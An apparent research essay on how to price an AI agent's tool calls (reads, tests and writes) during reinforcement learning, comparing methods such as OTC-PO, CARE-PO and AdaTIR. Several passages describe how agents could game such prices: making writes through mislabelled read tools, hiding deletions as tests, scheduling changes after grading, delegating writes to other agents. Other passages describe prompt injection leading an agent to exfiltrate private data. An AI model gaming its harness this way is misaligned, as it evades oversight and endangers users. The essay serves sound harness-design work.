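Many agents have a single shell tool that can run any command on a computer. If the designer labels it a write, listing files has the same price as deleting them, and if the designer labels it a read, deletions are free. Sorting by command name helps a little, since `ls` lists files and `rm` removes them. But `find` can list or delete files depending on its options, and adding `>` and a filename to a harmless command can make its output overwrite a file. A command that runs a script can do anything the script does.

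Looking at what the call changed is more reliable. In training, the designer owns the environment, so the harness can compare the files before and after each command and charge for the difference. ARE already logs every event, including each change in an app. However, comparing files misses some writes. A sent email doesn't show up as a changed file, so the harness has to log network traffic as well. A failed deletion changes nothing and looks like a read, so an agent could guess file names until a deletion succeeds and be charged only for that one. The harness should therefore also charge for any attempted write it can recognise.

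Some reads also change state. Opening a message may mark it as seen, so that the user never notices it. Fetching a link from an email may confirm an order or cancel a subscription, even though the request is a GET. A harness that detects writes by comparing states will count both as writes, along with every line that a read adds to an access log. The designer therefore needs a short list of changes to ignore, which should include log entries but not cancelled subscriptions. It is better to give the agent a way to read messages without marking them as seen than to penalize it for opening them.

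*Reads that expose private data.* Searching somebody's emails changes nothing, but it can be the first step in a theft. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol use Simon Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can see private data, reads content from strangers and can send things out. A stranger's web page or calendar invitation can contain instructions to collect the private data and send it away, and the model may follow them. According to the maintainers, the risk of an email search tool depends on what other tools the agent has in the same session.

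Charging more for email searches would therefore be a poor defence against data theft. It would discourage the agent from searching in every session, including those in which no data can leave. It would also only make theft less likely, whereas the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox for anything that needs a guarantee. Those controls have to cover reads too, because a web search sends its query to someone else's server, and the query can contain a password.

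Some tests can change live systems. A unit test for payment code may charge a real card if it is configured with the real account, and a dry run may actually perform the deletion if the tool ignores the dry-run option. The harness should therefore give the test price only to calls that it has itself sent to a copy or a sandbox, even if the command contains the word "test". This is especially important because a coding agent can usually edit the test files, and the test runner executes whatever they contain.

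On AppWorld, an action is a short Python program that can use many tools, so one call can make several writes. ACCORD treats the program as a write if any tool in it is one, so a program that deletes one file and a loop that deletes 400 each get a single review. A price per call would also be the same for both, and the agent would learn to put all its writes into one program, where it can't see the effect of the first before making the rest. The price therefore has to depend on how many things the program changes.

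Bundling reads is mostly harmless and saves turns. But if a program lists a folder and then deletes the old files regardless of what the list shows, the agent sees the list only after the files are gone. A program that deletes only the old files no script refers to does contain a real check, because what it finds determines what it deletes. Both programs use the same tools in the same order, so only someone who reads the code can tell which one contains the check.

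### A price list with three levels

The prices below use the same scale as before, on which a right result earns 1 and is worth $5 to the user. They are a starting point for a designer to adjust.

| Type | What counts | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Read | A call that changes nothing except what is on the short list of harmless traces | 0, or 0.005 for repeating a read when the agent has no reason to expect a new result |
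| Test | A call that the harness runs in a copy or sandbox | 0.005 |
| Write | Each lasting change beyond those the task needs | 0.05, plus a penalty of 10 if it destroys something the user needed |

At $5 a point, 0.005 points is 2.5 cents, close to the real cost of a listing late in a task. The 0.05 points for an unnecessary change is 25 cents, or 18 seconds of the user's time at $50 an hour, about as long as it takes to notice and remove a stray file.

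In the folder example, where one case in twenty contains a needed file, an agent that deletes at once now averages about 0.45. One that lists the folder first earns 1, and one that also does a dry run earns 0.995. An agent that lists the folder forty times is penalized for 39 repeats and earns 0.805. A penalty on the total number of calls couldn't produce this ranking, because it would deduct as much for the first listing as for the fortieth. With a penalty of 0.005, a test that catches 90% of errors is worth running as long as the error rate is above about 1 in 2,000.

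Ordinary GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can greatly exaggerate even a price of 0.005, as in the first folder example. The designer should therefore either drop that division or make tests free as well. The charge on repeats can stay, because exaggerating it discourages actions that the agent should give up anyway.

Penalizing only unnecessary writes also matters. If a user asks for updates to forty contacts and every write loses 0.05 points, a perfect attempt loses 2 points and ends at −1, while an agent that does nothing gets 0. Annotated solutions like Gaia2's show how many writes the task needs. Without them, a designer could take the smallest number of writes in any successful attempt at the same task and penalize other attempts for writes beyond that number.

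Agents can exploit each of these prices in a different way. When reads are free, the obvious exploit is to make changes through a tool labelled as a read. Suppose a "refresh" tool overwrites local files but is marked read-only. An agent that uses it instead of the ordinary write tool saves 0.05 per unnecessary change, so training will gradually favour it. This can happen without any intention to deceive, as long as some attempts happen to use the mislabelled tool. Charging by what changed prevents this if the harness can detect the change. If the harness identifies repeats by comparing commands, an agent can easily avoid the repeat charge by adding an option that makes no difference. Comparing results is better, but the harness must avoid charging for a second look that the agent had good reason to take. Rewarding reads instead of leaving them free would be worse, because it encourages calculator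 hacking, in which a model calls a search tool just to do arithmetic.

Because a test is priced at a tenth of an unnecessary write, an agent gains by getting its writes counted as tests. For example, it might put a deletion in a test file. This is harmless if the sandbox holds, but if it doesn't, a real deletion is charged as a test. A subtler problem arises when the agent can copy the sandbox's contents back. It can make 400 changes in the sandbox and then transfer them all in a single call, so the harness should count the changes again when they reach the real environment.

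Pricing writes gives an agent an incentive to make changes that the harness doesn't count. It could schedule a job to run after the grader has finished, or get another agent to do the work. In one part of Gaia2, the main agent can't use the apps directly and has to ask other agents to make changes for it. If the harness counted only the main agent's own calls, it wouldn't charge for any of those changes. The harness therefore has to count every change that results from the attempt, and the simulation has to keep running for a while after the agent reports that it has finished.

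An agent can also reduce its charges for writes by skipping ones that protect the user. Before deleting the old files, a careful agent might copy them to a backup folder. The copy is a lasting change that the task doesn't strictly need, so it would add a charge of 0.05 per file here, and Gaia2's verifier would fail the attempt. A designer can use the Model Context Protocol's distinction between adding and destroying to set aside a backup folder where adding a copy is charged 0.005, the same as a test, while deleting or overwriting still counts as a write.

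## Charging for tool calls during training

After setting a price for each action, a designer must decide how the price enters the reward. An additive charge subtracts a fixed amount for each call, as in the folder example. A multiplicative charge multiplies the reward for the result by an efficiency factor that shrinks as the agent makes more calls. The main experiments with both kinds of charge train models to answer questions using search, code or image tools, and they charge for every call, whatever its type. They are therefore better evidence of how a charge works in training than of whether an agent will still look before it deletes something.

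### Adding a charge or multiplying the reward

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and each tool call subtracts 0.1. An agent that needs twelve calls to answer a hard question correctly earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. An agent that looks nothing up and guesses wrongly earns 0, so training favours the wrong guess. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently* when they added a reward for using few tools to the reward for a right answer. The model raised its total reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

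A low enough price prevents that ranking. If the harness stops every attempt after twenty calls, any price below 0.05 keeps a success with twenty calls above a failure with none. But an additive charge also ranks failures against each other. On a question that is too hard for the model, four wrong attempts with 0, 2, 4 and 6 calls get GRPO scores of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, and as in the folder example, these scores are the same at any price. The model therefore learns to give up early on the questions where it most needs to look things up.

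Multiplying the correctness reward by the efficiency factor removes this pressure. A wrong answer scores 0 whatever the factor is, so the four failures tie and the model learns nothing from them. Every success also scores higher than every failure, as long as the factor stays above zero.

Multiplying the reward by an efficiency factor only works if failures don't have negative rewards. *OpenThinkIMG* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to use image tools with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and no penalty for calls. If a factor halved the reward of wasteful attempts, a wasteful failure would score −0.5 and an efficient one −1. *Learning When Not to Act* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives badly formatted attempts a reward of −1 and multiplies it by its efficiency factor. Under the formula as printed, the model can reduce the penalty for such an attempt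 by making more calls.

The efficiency factor would also shrink the penalty of −10 for a wrong deletion, so an agent that wasted enough calls to halve its factor would lose only 5. The designer should therefore apply the factor only to the reward for success, and subtract penalties for damage afterwards. *ToolSciVer* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward for a model that checks scientific claims against tables and charts. It multiplies the reward for a correct, well-formatted answer by an efficiency factor, and separately deducts points for overlong answers and failed tool calls, including 0.03 for the first call that fails to run.

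### How GRPO changes the size of a charge

Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) show in *Act Wisely* that a small additive charge almost disappears under GRPO when some attempts are right and others wrong. Suppose each call lowers the reward by 0.005, and a group has two right attempts and two wrong ones, with one attempt in each pair making 2 calls and the other making 10. The right attempts get advantages of +1.04 and +0.96, so the eight extra calls hardly matter. A small charge can therefore be too weak on questions the model sometimes gets wrong, but GRPO exaggerates it when every attempt succeeds, as in the ordinary folders.

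The proposed solution scores correctness and efficiency separately. The correctness score compares all attempts in the usual way. The efficiency score compares only the correct attempts, using a reward of 1/(T + 1) for an attempt with T calls, and is zero if fewer than two attempts are correct. Training adds the two scores, with a weight of 1 on correctness and 0.15 on efficiency. In one comparison, tool use fell from 98% under ordinary GRPO to 2% with this method, and accuracy rose.

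The result was sensitive to the weight given to the efficiency score. On questions that require reasoning about scientific charts, accuracy was 51.0% without the score, 54.1% at a weight of 0.15 and 51.5% at 0.20. Yan and colleagues attribute the decline at 0.20 to the model making fewer tool calls than it needed.

For an agent that changes things, even an efficiency weight of 0.15 can be far too high. In an ordinary folder, every attempt succeeds, so the efficiency score rewards deleting at once. In a folder with a needed file, the correctness score rewards listing the contents first. The two rewards are equally strong before weighting, but there are nineteen ordinary folders for each dangerous one, so any efficiency weight above 1/19, or about 0.05, trains the agent to delete without looking. Scoring efficiency only among correct attempts stops failures from earning credit for using few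 calls, but an unchecked deletion that happens to be correct still earns it.

A designer can also avoid combining the goals of correctness and fewer tool calls into a single reward. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method whose second stage ranks attempts by Pareto dominance, where one attempt beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. By that test alone, neither a wrong guess with no calls nor a right answer with twelve calls beats the other, so the designer still needs a way to put correctness first.

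### Measuring calls against the shortest correct attempt

A fixed price per call charges a hard question more than an easy one, simply because it takes more calls. Wang and colleagues avoid this with OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization), an early design that compares each attempt with the fewest calls that were enough for the same question. Nobody knows that number in advance, so the GRPO version of the method uses the lowest number of calls in any right attempt so far. If an attempt makes *m* calls and the lowest number is *n*, its reward for a right answer is multiplied by

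sin(mπ / (m + n)) when n is above 0

cos(mπ / (2m + c)) when n is 0

where *c* is a constant that Wang and colleagues set to the maximum number of calls. An attempt that matches the lowest number gets a factor of 1. One that uses twice as many calls gets 0.87, whether that means two calls instead of one or twenty instead of ten.

In a version for PPO, an older training method that doesn't compare attempts in groups, the method cut the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B from 3.28 searches per question to 1.04 on a set of factual questions, while its accuracy stayed at about 45%. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5% under PPO but rose from 40.4% to 44.4% under GRPO. On a mathematics competition, a smaller model's accuracy dropped from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of one problem out of thirty. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a later method, cites a 14.2% loss of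 accuracy for OTC-PO, which matches this drop as a share of the original 23.3%.

Wang and colleagues also report tool productivity, the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. It is a poor guide for a designer who wants an agent to check its work. The trained 7B model scored 0.43 on the factual questions, but a model that guessed at the answers, got 5% right and made one call per hundred questions would score 5.

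The shortest correct attempt is also a bad standard when checks prevent rare errors, because it is often one that skipped the check and got lucky. In an ordinary folder, deleting at once is correct and takes one call, so it gets a factor of 1. Listing the files first takes two calls and gets 0.87. If one folder in twenty contains a needed file, deleting at once fails there and gets 0, while listing first becomes the shortest correct attempt and gets 1. Over the twenty folders, the agent that never looks averages 0.95 and the careful agent averages 0.87, so OTC-PO would train the agent to stop looking even without any distortion from GRPO's division.

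Chen and colleagues also measure calls against the shortest correct attempt, but they reduce the charge as more attempts fail, because a uniform charge can suppress useful exploration on hard questions. If 12 of 16 attempts are wrong, only a quarter of the reward for a right answer depends on its number of calls. They disable tools in at least two of the 16 attempts, because a model trained with tools rarely tries without them, which leaves no way to tell during training whether it needs them. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average performance rose by 7% to 10% and calls fell by 18% to 25%.

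This would not protect the listing, though. All the attempts in an ordinary folder succeed, so the method treats the folder as easy and applies the full charge. The success rate measures how often errors happen, but not how much harm one would do. A designer could still use forced attempts without a check, over many folders, to measure how often skipping the listing causes a loss. That rate is needed to work out what the listing is worth.

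### Keeping an expensive success above the average

GRPO can make a correct attempt less probable even when every correct attempt gets a higher reward than every failed one. Suppose one attempt succeeds with one call, another succeeds with twenty, and two fail. OTC-PO's factor reduces the twenty-call attempt's reward to 0.15, which is below the group's average of 0.29, so its score is −0.33. Training then makes everything in that attempt less probable, including any checks that made it correct. If the factor could not fall below 0.5, the same attempt would score +0.30.

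A lower limit doesn't always help. When every attempt in a group is right, the one charged the most scores below average whatever the limit is. But when most attempts at a question fail, a limit can keep training from discouraging a slow, careful success.

### What CARE-PO counts as a removable call

The most complete of these designs is CARE-PO (Controllable Anchored Relative Efficiency Policy Optimization). Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) first measured how many of an agent's tool calls were unnecessary. They collected 221 attempts by the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of the open model Qwen3.5 to answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require many steps and several kinds of tool. A judge model marked every call that the agent could have deleted or merged with a neighbouring one. It marked at least one call in 82.8% of the attempts, and 68.0% of all calls. The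 problem was about equally common in both models.

The judge found three kinds of problem in the 183 attempts that had removable calls. Many attempts had more than one.

| Problem | Share of these attempts | How often those attempts were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that return nothing new and relevant | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Near-copies of earlier calls | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Clues that the agent saw but didn't follow up | 41.5% | 73.7% |

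In one attempt, six searches returned a link to the right World Bank table, but the agent never opened it. The agent used all twenty of its allowed calls without giving an answer, and only five of them had brought it closer to an answer.

Ye and colleagues conclude that charging by a simple count of calls covers the most common problem but misses most of the harm in the other two. The error rates suggest that it is sensible to charge for repeated calls, though they don't prove that repeats cause wrong answers, since a hard question can lead an agent both to repeat itself and to fail. A mechanical rule that compared tools, arguments and results flagged 1,307 of 7,964 calls as near-copies, and the judge labeled 99.8% of those removable.

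### A budget fixed before training

CARE-PO sets a reference budget for each task before training starts. A judge model reduces a successful attempt from a public dataset to the shortest chain of essential steps, and the length of that chain is the budget. The names and facts that those steps had to retrieve form an evidence checklist. A second prompt has the judge presume that the budget is too low and check whether each step follows from the question or from an earlier result. The agent being trained isn't involved in setting the budget, so its lucky guesses can't lower it.

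The reward for an attempt is

R = [c + (1 − c) × b × Cov] × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

u = (calls + repeated calls) / budget + (1 − Cov)

Here *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and Cov is the share of the checklist that appears in the tool results. The number *b*, at most 0.30, sets the partial credit a wrong attempt gets for the evidence it found. The penalty *u* is measured in budgets. A call that exactly repeats an earlier one counts twice, and missing half the evidence adds half a budget. Tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and γ sets how steep it is.

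If the agent gathers all the evidence and repeats nothing, using exactly the budgeted number of calls gives a factor of 1. At γ = 1, going one call over reduces the factor to about 0.84 on a three-call budget, but only to about 0.95 on a ten-call budget. The following table compares the reward for a correct attempt under three kinds of charge, where the reference budget is three calls and the shortest correct attempt also takes three.

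| Calls | Subtract 0.1 per call | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 12 | −0.20 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 20 | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

CARE-PO's factor always stays between 0.5 and 1.5. A wrong attempt can earn at most 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, so it always earns less than a right one. But because of the lower limit, extra calls barely reduce the reward once the agent has used several times its budget. Going from 12 calls to 20 lowers a right attempt's reward by less than 0.01, so the charge gives the agent hardly any reason to break out of a long loop. The agent's main reason to avoid loops is that they usually end in a wrong answer. Almost all of the 9B base model's attempts that reached the twenty-call limit were wrong.

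The same training run also teaches the model two effort tiers, which the user selects with a tag in the prompt. γ is 1.5 at the low tier and 1/1.5 at the high tier, so the penalty for a call near the budget is 2.25 times as large at the low tier. The high tier also gives more partial credit for evidence. On one GAIA question, the 27B model answered correctly with three calls at the low tier and seven at the high tier. It used the four extra calls for checking, running two searches to cross-check an identifier and two short programs to verify a field.

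### Results on GAIA and on other questions

Ye and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3.5 on 300 tasks and tested them on the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set. They also trained each size with their own version of OTC-PO. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of tool calls in brackets.

| Model | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low tier | CARE-PO, high tier |
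|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9B | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| 27B | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

CARE-PO increased accuracy and reduced calls in five of its six results. In the sixth, the 9B model at the low tier, calls fell by 58.6% with no statistically significant change in accuracy. The amount of text this model processed fell even further, by 67%, because it had less to reread in later turns. The extra calls at the high tier came with higher accuracy only for the 9B model. The 27B model did better at the low tier, so a larger allowance didn't reliably lead to useful checking.

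Much of the saving came from hopeless attempts. Before training, 15.6% of the 9B model's attempts hit the twenty-call limit. At the low tier, only 1.4% did, and the calls saved in such attempts made up 58.5% of the total reduction. This saves money for whoever pays for the runs, but a designer could get part of the saving without charging for calls in training, by having the harness interrupt an agent that keeps repeating itself.

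The models then answered questions from four other benchmarks, most of which take two steps of research. The 27B model's accuracy didn't change significantly. The 4B model held its accuracy at the low tier and improved on three of the four benchmarks at the high tier. The 9B model lost accuracy on all four at both tiers. Its accuracy on 2Wiki, one of the four, fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at the low tier and to 70.4% at the high tier. On Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions, it made 0.50 calls per question at the low tier and got 43% right, compared with more than 60% before training.

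Ye and colleagues explain that two-step questions contain little waste, so further cuts soon remove calls the agent needs. The training tasks may have made this worse, because the team kept only tasks whose original attempt used at least twice as many calls as the reference budget. Every training task therefore had calls to spare. A designer who wants an agent to recognise when it has nothing to cut should also include tasks where the shortest sound attempt uses every call.

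### Call collapse

When Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with OTC-PO, its calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300. This call collapse also happened in a longer run of 1,000 steps, where the model's success rate on the training tasks fell too. The 4B and 9B models didn't show call collapse. The 27B model's GAIA result in the table comes from a checkpoint saved before the collapse. Even that checkpoint made only 0.42 calls per question on Bamboogle and got 45.6% right, compared with 72.0% for CARE-PO's low tier.

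Under OTC-PO's formula, a collapse could start with a lucky guess. Suppose the shortest correct attempt at a question has used three calls, so a three-call success has a factor of 1. If the model then guesses correctly without any calls, the factor for a three-call success drops to 0.59, given the four-call limit that Wang and colleagues used for search. The GRPO version keeps the lowest number of calls from earlier passes through the data, so one lucky guess lowers the reward for looking up the answer for the rest of training. A larger model knows more answers and probably makes more lucky guesses, which would fit with only the largest model collapsing.

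Once a model has stopped making tool calls, it is hard to train it to make them again. GRPO compares attempts within a group, so if none of them includes a call, the model can't learn from that group that a search would have helped. GRPO can still favour right guesses over wrong ones.

CARE-PO therefore adds the successful attempt from the original dataset to each group of eight new ones. If all eight new attempts make no calls and fail, the added attempt raises the average, so each of the eight scores −0.35 instead of zero. The added attempt usually scores below average because it was long to begin with, but training never penalizes it for this. In the last fifth of training, between 0.28% and 2.22% of attempts made no calls, depending on model size.

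The protection fails if all eight attempts guess correctly without calls. Each guess then earns 1 and the long added attempt earns about half that, so each guess gets a score of +0.35 and becomes more probable. This does no harm when the model knows the answer. The experiments also don't show which part of CARE-PO prevents collapse, because it differs from OTC-PO in its budget, its checklist and the added attempt, and Ye and colleagues report no run that removes only the added attempt. They also cite reports of search agents collapsing in training, so a charge on calls may not be the only cause.

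### How CARE-PO treats useful caution

The same judge that diagnosed the waste also sorted the calls that training removed from the 9B model at the low tier. It labelled 58% as repeats, 20% as adding nothing new, and 21% as necessary. The model had dropped 4.84 calls per question, so about one necessary call was lost per question. By the judge's count, the model had made a little over three necessary calls per question before training, so it lost nearly a third of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but that figure also includes any gain from the model no longer getting stuck in loops.

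The true loss of useful caution is probably larger, because the judge counts some checks as waste. Its category of calls that add nothing includes "over-verification", in which the agent keeps confirming a fact after it has enough information to finish. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) similarly lists "confirmatory" calls, which a model makes after writing its answer to a mathematics problem, as a pattern of inefficiency. Some of these calls are pointless, but a call that could reveal a mistake in time to correct it is still a check.

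When sorting the removed calls, the judge also had the correct answer and the whole attempt. This makes it easy to dismiss a search that confirmed a right answer, but the agent had to decide whether to search without access to the correct answer. The reference budget has the same bias because it comes from a successful attempt, after the judge had removed everything that turned out not to matter.

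The charge for checking an answer is also high. On a three-call budget at γ = 1, a fourth call to verify an answer multiplies the reward by 0.84. The check raises the expected reward only if it increases the chance of a right answer by a relative 19% or more, for example from 80% to just over 95%. An agent that is already right more than 84% of the time can't gain from any check, even a perfect one. If a right answer is worth $5, the charge for the fourth call is about 80 cents, while the actual cost of listing a folder late in a task is about 2 cents.

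A correct guess, however, earns as much as a correct answer that the agent researched with its full budget, and more than one that it researched and then verified with an extra call. This is because an attempt with no calls and no evidence is charged exactly one budget, all of it for the missing evidence, so its factor is 1. Guessing is still risky, because a wrong answer earns nothing.

All of CARE-PO's training and test tasks are question answering, so skipping a check can at worst produce a wrong answer, and the reward never goes below zero. The experiments show that a model can drop most of its tool calls and still answer GAIA questions as well as before. They don't test tasks where one skipped check in twenty destroys something, such as a file that somebody needed.

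CARE-PO's checklist could nevertheless help with such tasks. Suppose the budget for the folder task is two calls, one to list and one to delete, and the listing is the only item on the checklist. An agent that lists first uses its full budget and gets a factor of 1. An agent that deletes at once uses half the budget but misses all the evidence, so its cost is 1.5 times the budget and its factor at γ = 1 is 0.77, even when the deletion is right. The careful agent therefore earns more in all twenty folders, whereas OTC-PO favours the careless one in nineteen.

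The designer would have to add the listing to the checklist by hand. CARE-PO's judge keeps only the steps that a successful attempt needed, and listing an ordinary folder turns up nothing that changes the result, so the judge would probably remove that step. The checklist also doesn't measure whether the agent took into account what it found. An item counts as covered once it appears in any tool result, so an agent that lists the folder and then deletes the template anyway still gets full credit for the evidence.

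## Scaling the allowance to the difficulty of the task

A fixed penalty per call can make giving up the better choice for an agent on tasks that need many calls, even when the user would want it to try. If success earns a reward of 1 and each call subtracts 0.04, an agent attempting a hard task that takes twelve calls and succeeds 30% of the time earns 0.30 − 0.48 = −0.18 on average, while giving up at once earns 0. But if a right answer is worth $5 to the user and a call costs 2.2 cents, the attempt is worth $1.50 on average and costs 26 cents.

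The agent would gain from attempting a hard task if each call were priced at its real cost, 0.0044. But under GRPO, a price that low has almost no effect on training when some attempts are right and others wrong, so a designer who wants fewer calls has a reason to raise it. A price high enough to eliminate wasted calls on easy tasks can make hard ones not worth attempting.

### Where the next check gains most

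Suppose an agent has to write a complicated spreadsheet formula and enter a payment, and can make four checks in total. The formula starts with a 50% chance of error and the payment with 10%. Each check halves the remaining chance of error.

| Check | Gain in success on the formula | Gain in success on the payment |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Second | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Third | 0.0625 | 0.0125 |
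| Fourth | 0.031 | 0.006 |

Each check should go to the task where it most raises the chance of success. The first three go to the formula, because even the third raises that chance more than a first check on the payment would. The fourth goes to the payment. This gives an expected 0.9375 + 0.95 = 1.8875 successes, compared with 0.875 + 0.975 = 1.85 for an even split.

The rule can also apply within a task. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), for example, compares alternative next actions only at selected steps of a coding task. But applying the rule one check at a time works only if each check adds less than the one before, which isn't true of checks that help only in combination. The rule also doesn't always give the hardest task the largest allowance. A task that the agent can't solve with any number of checks should get none, and a task with a tight deadline, like Gaia2's cab order, may leave no time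 for a large allowance.

### Stakes

Suppose an error in the payment does ten times as much harm as an error in the formula. Every gain in the payment column is then ten times as large, so the first check should go to the payment. The expected loss is lowest, at 0.375, with either two checks on each task or one on the formula and three on the payment. A designer who looked only at difficulty would keep the earlier split of three on the formula and one on the payment, because the payment is still the easier task, and the expected loss would be 0.5625.

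*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) recommends that models check more where errors are likely and less where earlier evidence gives confidence. This is good advice for the mathematics and logic in a reasoning trace, where one mistake is about as bad as another. When an agent can delete files or move money, the amount of checking should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Estimating difficulty

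The model's own success rate is the estimate of difficulty that takes the least extra compute, since GRPO already makes several attempts at each task. It is noisy when there are few attempts. If the model solves a task 20% of the time, it will fail all of eight attempts about 17% of the time, and all of sixteen about 3% of the time. *Nice Fold or Hero Call* (2026), which puts tasks with no successful attempt into a separate "zero-return" category, found sixteen attempts sufficient.

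A predictor can estimate a task's difficulty before the first attempt. In an early example, *Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld et al., 2024), a trained predictor estimated how much extra computation would improve each answer. Models are poor at judging this themselves from the task description alone. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026), models chose their own reasoning effort that way, and their choices had no consistent advantage over random ones.

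Starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt failed an external check worked better. Compared with always using the highest effort, this raised the success rate of the model Kimi K3 on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, from 73.0% to 84.3% and cut its cost by 30.5%. The method needs a reliable checker and a task where a failed attempt does no harm. It would suit a coding task in a sandbox but not a deletion, where the failed first attempt has already destroyed the file.

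A designer can also measure difficulty before training starts. CARE-PO's reference budget is one example. According to Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers also use per-problem token budgets and penalise attempts that exceed them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt each of 30,000 problems eight times. They labelled a problem easy if at least 75% of the attempts succeeded and hard if at most 25% did, and discarded problems the model always or never solved.

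Such labels are valid only for the model that produced them. The full problem set suited a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model stopped improving on it until the researchers selected problems to match its ability.

In the folder example, discarding problems with 100% success would also help by removing most of the ordinary folders, where attempts differ only in price, and keeping the dangerous ones. But the agent would then practise mainly on folders that contain a needed file, and could learn to expect one in every folder.

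### A length penalty scaled by the success rate

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, scale a charge on reasoning tokens by how often the model solves the problem. The reward for an attempt is

c − β × L × max(p, 1/K)

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *L* is the number of tokens, *p* is the share of the *K* attempts that were right, and β sets the price. (The paper defines the length term in two ways. This is the reading under which longer attempts pay more.) With β at one ten-millionth, 1,000 extra tokens cost 0.0001 when every attempt is right and a quarter of that when one attempt in four is.

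After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model used about half as many tokens with little change in accuracy. It used 5.35 times as many tokens on the hardest 30% of problems as on the easiest 30%, up from 2.41 times. Much of that change must come from shorter answers to easy problems. The test stopped every answer at 4,096 tokens, and the original model already averaged 3,906 on the hardest set, so longer answers to those problems could barely have raised the ratio.

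The scaling also has less effect than the formula suggests, because Xiang and colleagues trained with GRPO. All attempts in a group share the same *p*, so when they are all right or all wrong, dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels the scaling. The model therefore still learns to give up sooner on the problems the method is meant to spare. When a group contains both right and wrong attempts, the charge hardly matters whatever *p* is.

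Applying the penalty only to correct answers removes the pressure on failed attempts. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) notes that earlier work on Short-RL found this can also make training more stable, for reasons that were still unclear.

### AdaTIR

*AdaTIR* applies a difficulty-dependent charge to tool calls, in models that solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. It defines difficulty as the share of attempts that fail. If that share is below 0.8, each right attempt has this amount subtracted from its efficiency reward:

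λ × sin(π/2 × m/M)

where *m* is the number of calls, *M* is the maximum allowed and λ sets the size of the charge. Wrong attempts pay nothing. The charge works as a switch: with sixteen attempts, it is off when three are right and fully on when four are.

The method then computes separate GRPO scores for correctness, A, and efficiency, E, and combines them for a right attempt as

A + 0.9 × clip(E, −b, b), with b = 0.99 × |A| + 0.0001

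Clipping keeps E between −*b* and *b*. The charge can therefore remove most of a right attempt's positive score, but in a mixed group it can almost never make that score negative. When every attempt is right, A is zero, so efficiency can change a score by at most 0.00009.

In the folder example, that limit would keep the agent listing files before it deletes them. Deleting at once in an ordinary folder would score +0.00009, compared with +1.73 for a flat penalty under ordinary GRPO. In a folder with a needed file, the three attempts that list first would score +0.06 each, and the one that deletes at once would score −1.73. One such folder would outweigh about 10,000 ordinary ones, so the agent would keep listing even if far fewer than one folder in twenty held a needed file. This is a prediction from the formula, since the experiments involved no deletions.

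They do show that the limit matters. On the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition with thirty problems, a model trained with the charge but without the clipped scores made 0.27 calls per problem and got 20.0% right. With the clipped scores, it made 0.70 calls per problem and got 26.7% right. The difference is only two problems, but training without the clipping also became unstable and collapsed after about 1,100 steps.

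Training a 7-billion-parameter model with AdaTIR instead of ordinary GRPO cut its tool calls on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem and raised its accuracy from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell only from 2.02 to 1.45 per problem, and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%.

The comparison with OTC-PO is weaker evidence. It also includes ToRL, which trains a model to use the interpreter without charging for it. These are the AIME 2025 results for 1.5-billion-parameter models:

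| Method | Call limit | Accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToRL | 3 | 23.3% | 2.3 |
| OTC-PO | 3 | 20.0% | 1.1 |
| ToRL | 1 | 26.7% | 1.0 |
| AdaTIR | 1 | 26.7% | 0.7 |

The paper's text gives a limit of one call for all three methods, but its table lists a limit of three for OTC-PO. ToRL scored higher with the lower limit, so AdaTIR's lead over OTC-PO could come partly from the difference in limits. In the like-for-like comparison, with ToRL also limited to one call, AdaTIR matched ToRL's accuracy on AIME 2025 with 30% fewer calls and solved two more problems on AIME 2024 with 44% fewer calls.

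### What shorter reasoning does to checking

Shorter reasoning could mean the same checks in fewer words, or fewer checks. Before and after training, Xiang and colleagues counted phrases typical of different activities, such as "verify" and "confirm" for checking or "wait" for backtracking.

| Activity | Before, per answer | After, per answer | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 269.3 | 125.9 | 47% |
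| Planning | 24 | 10.8 | 45% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 | 13.3 | 38% |
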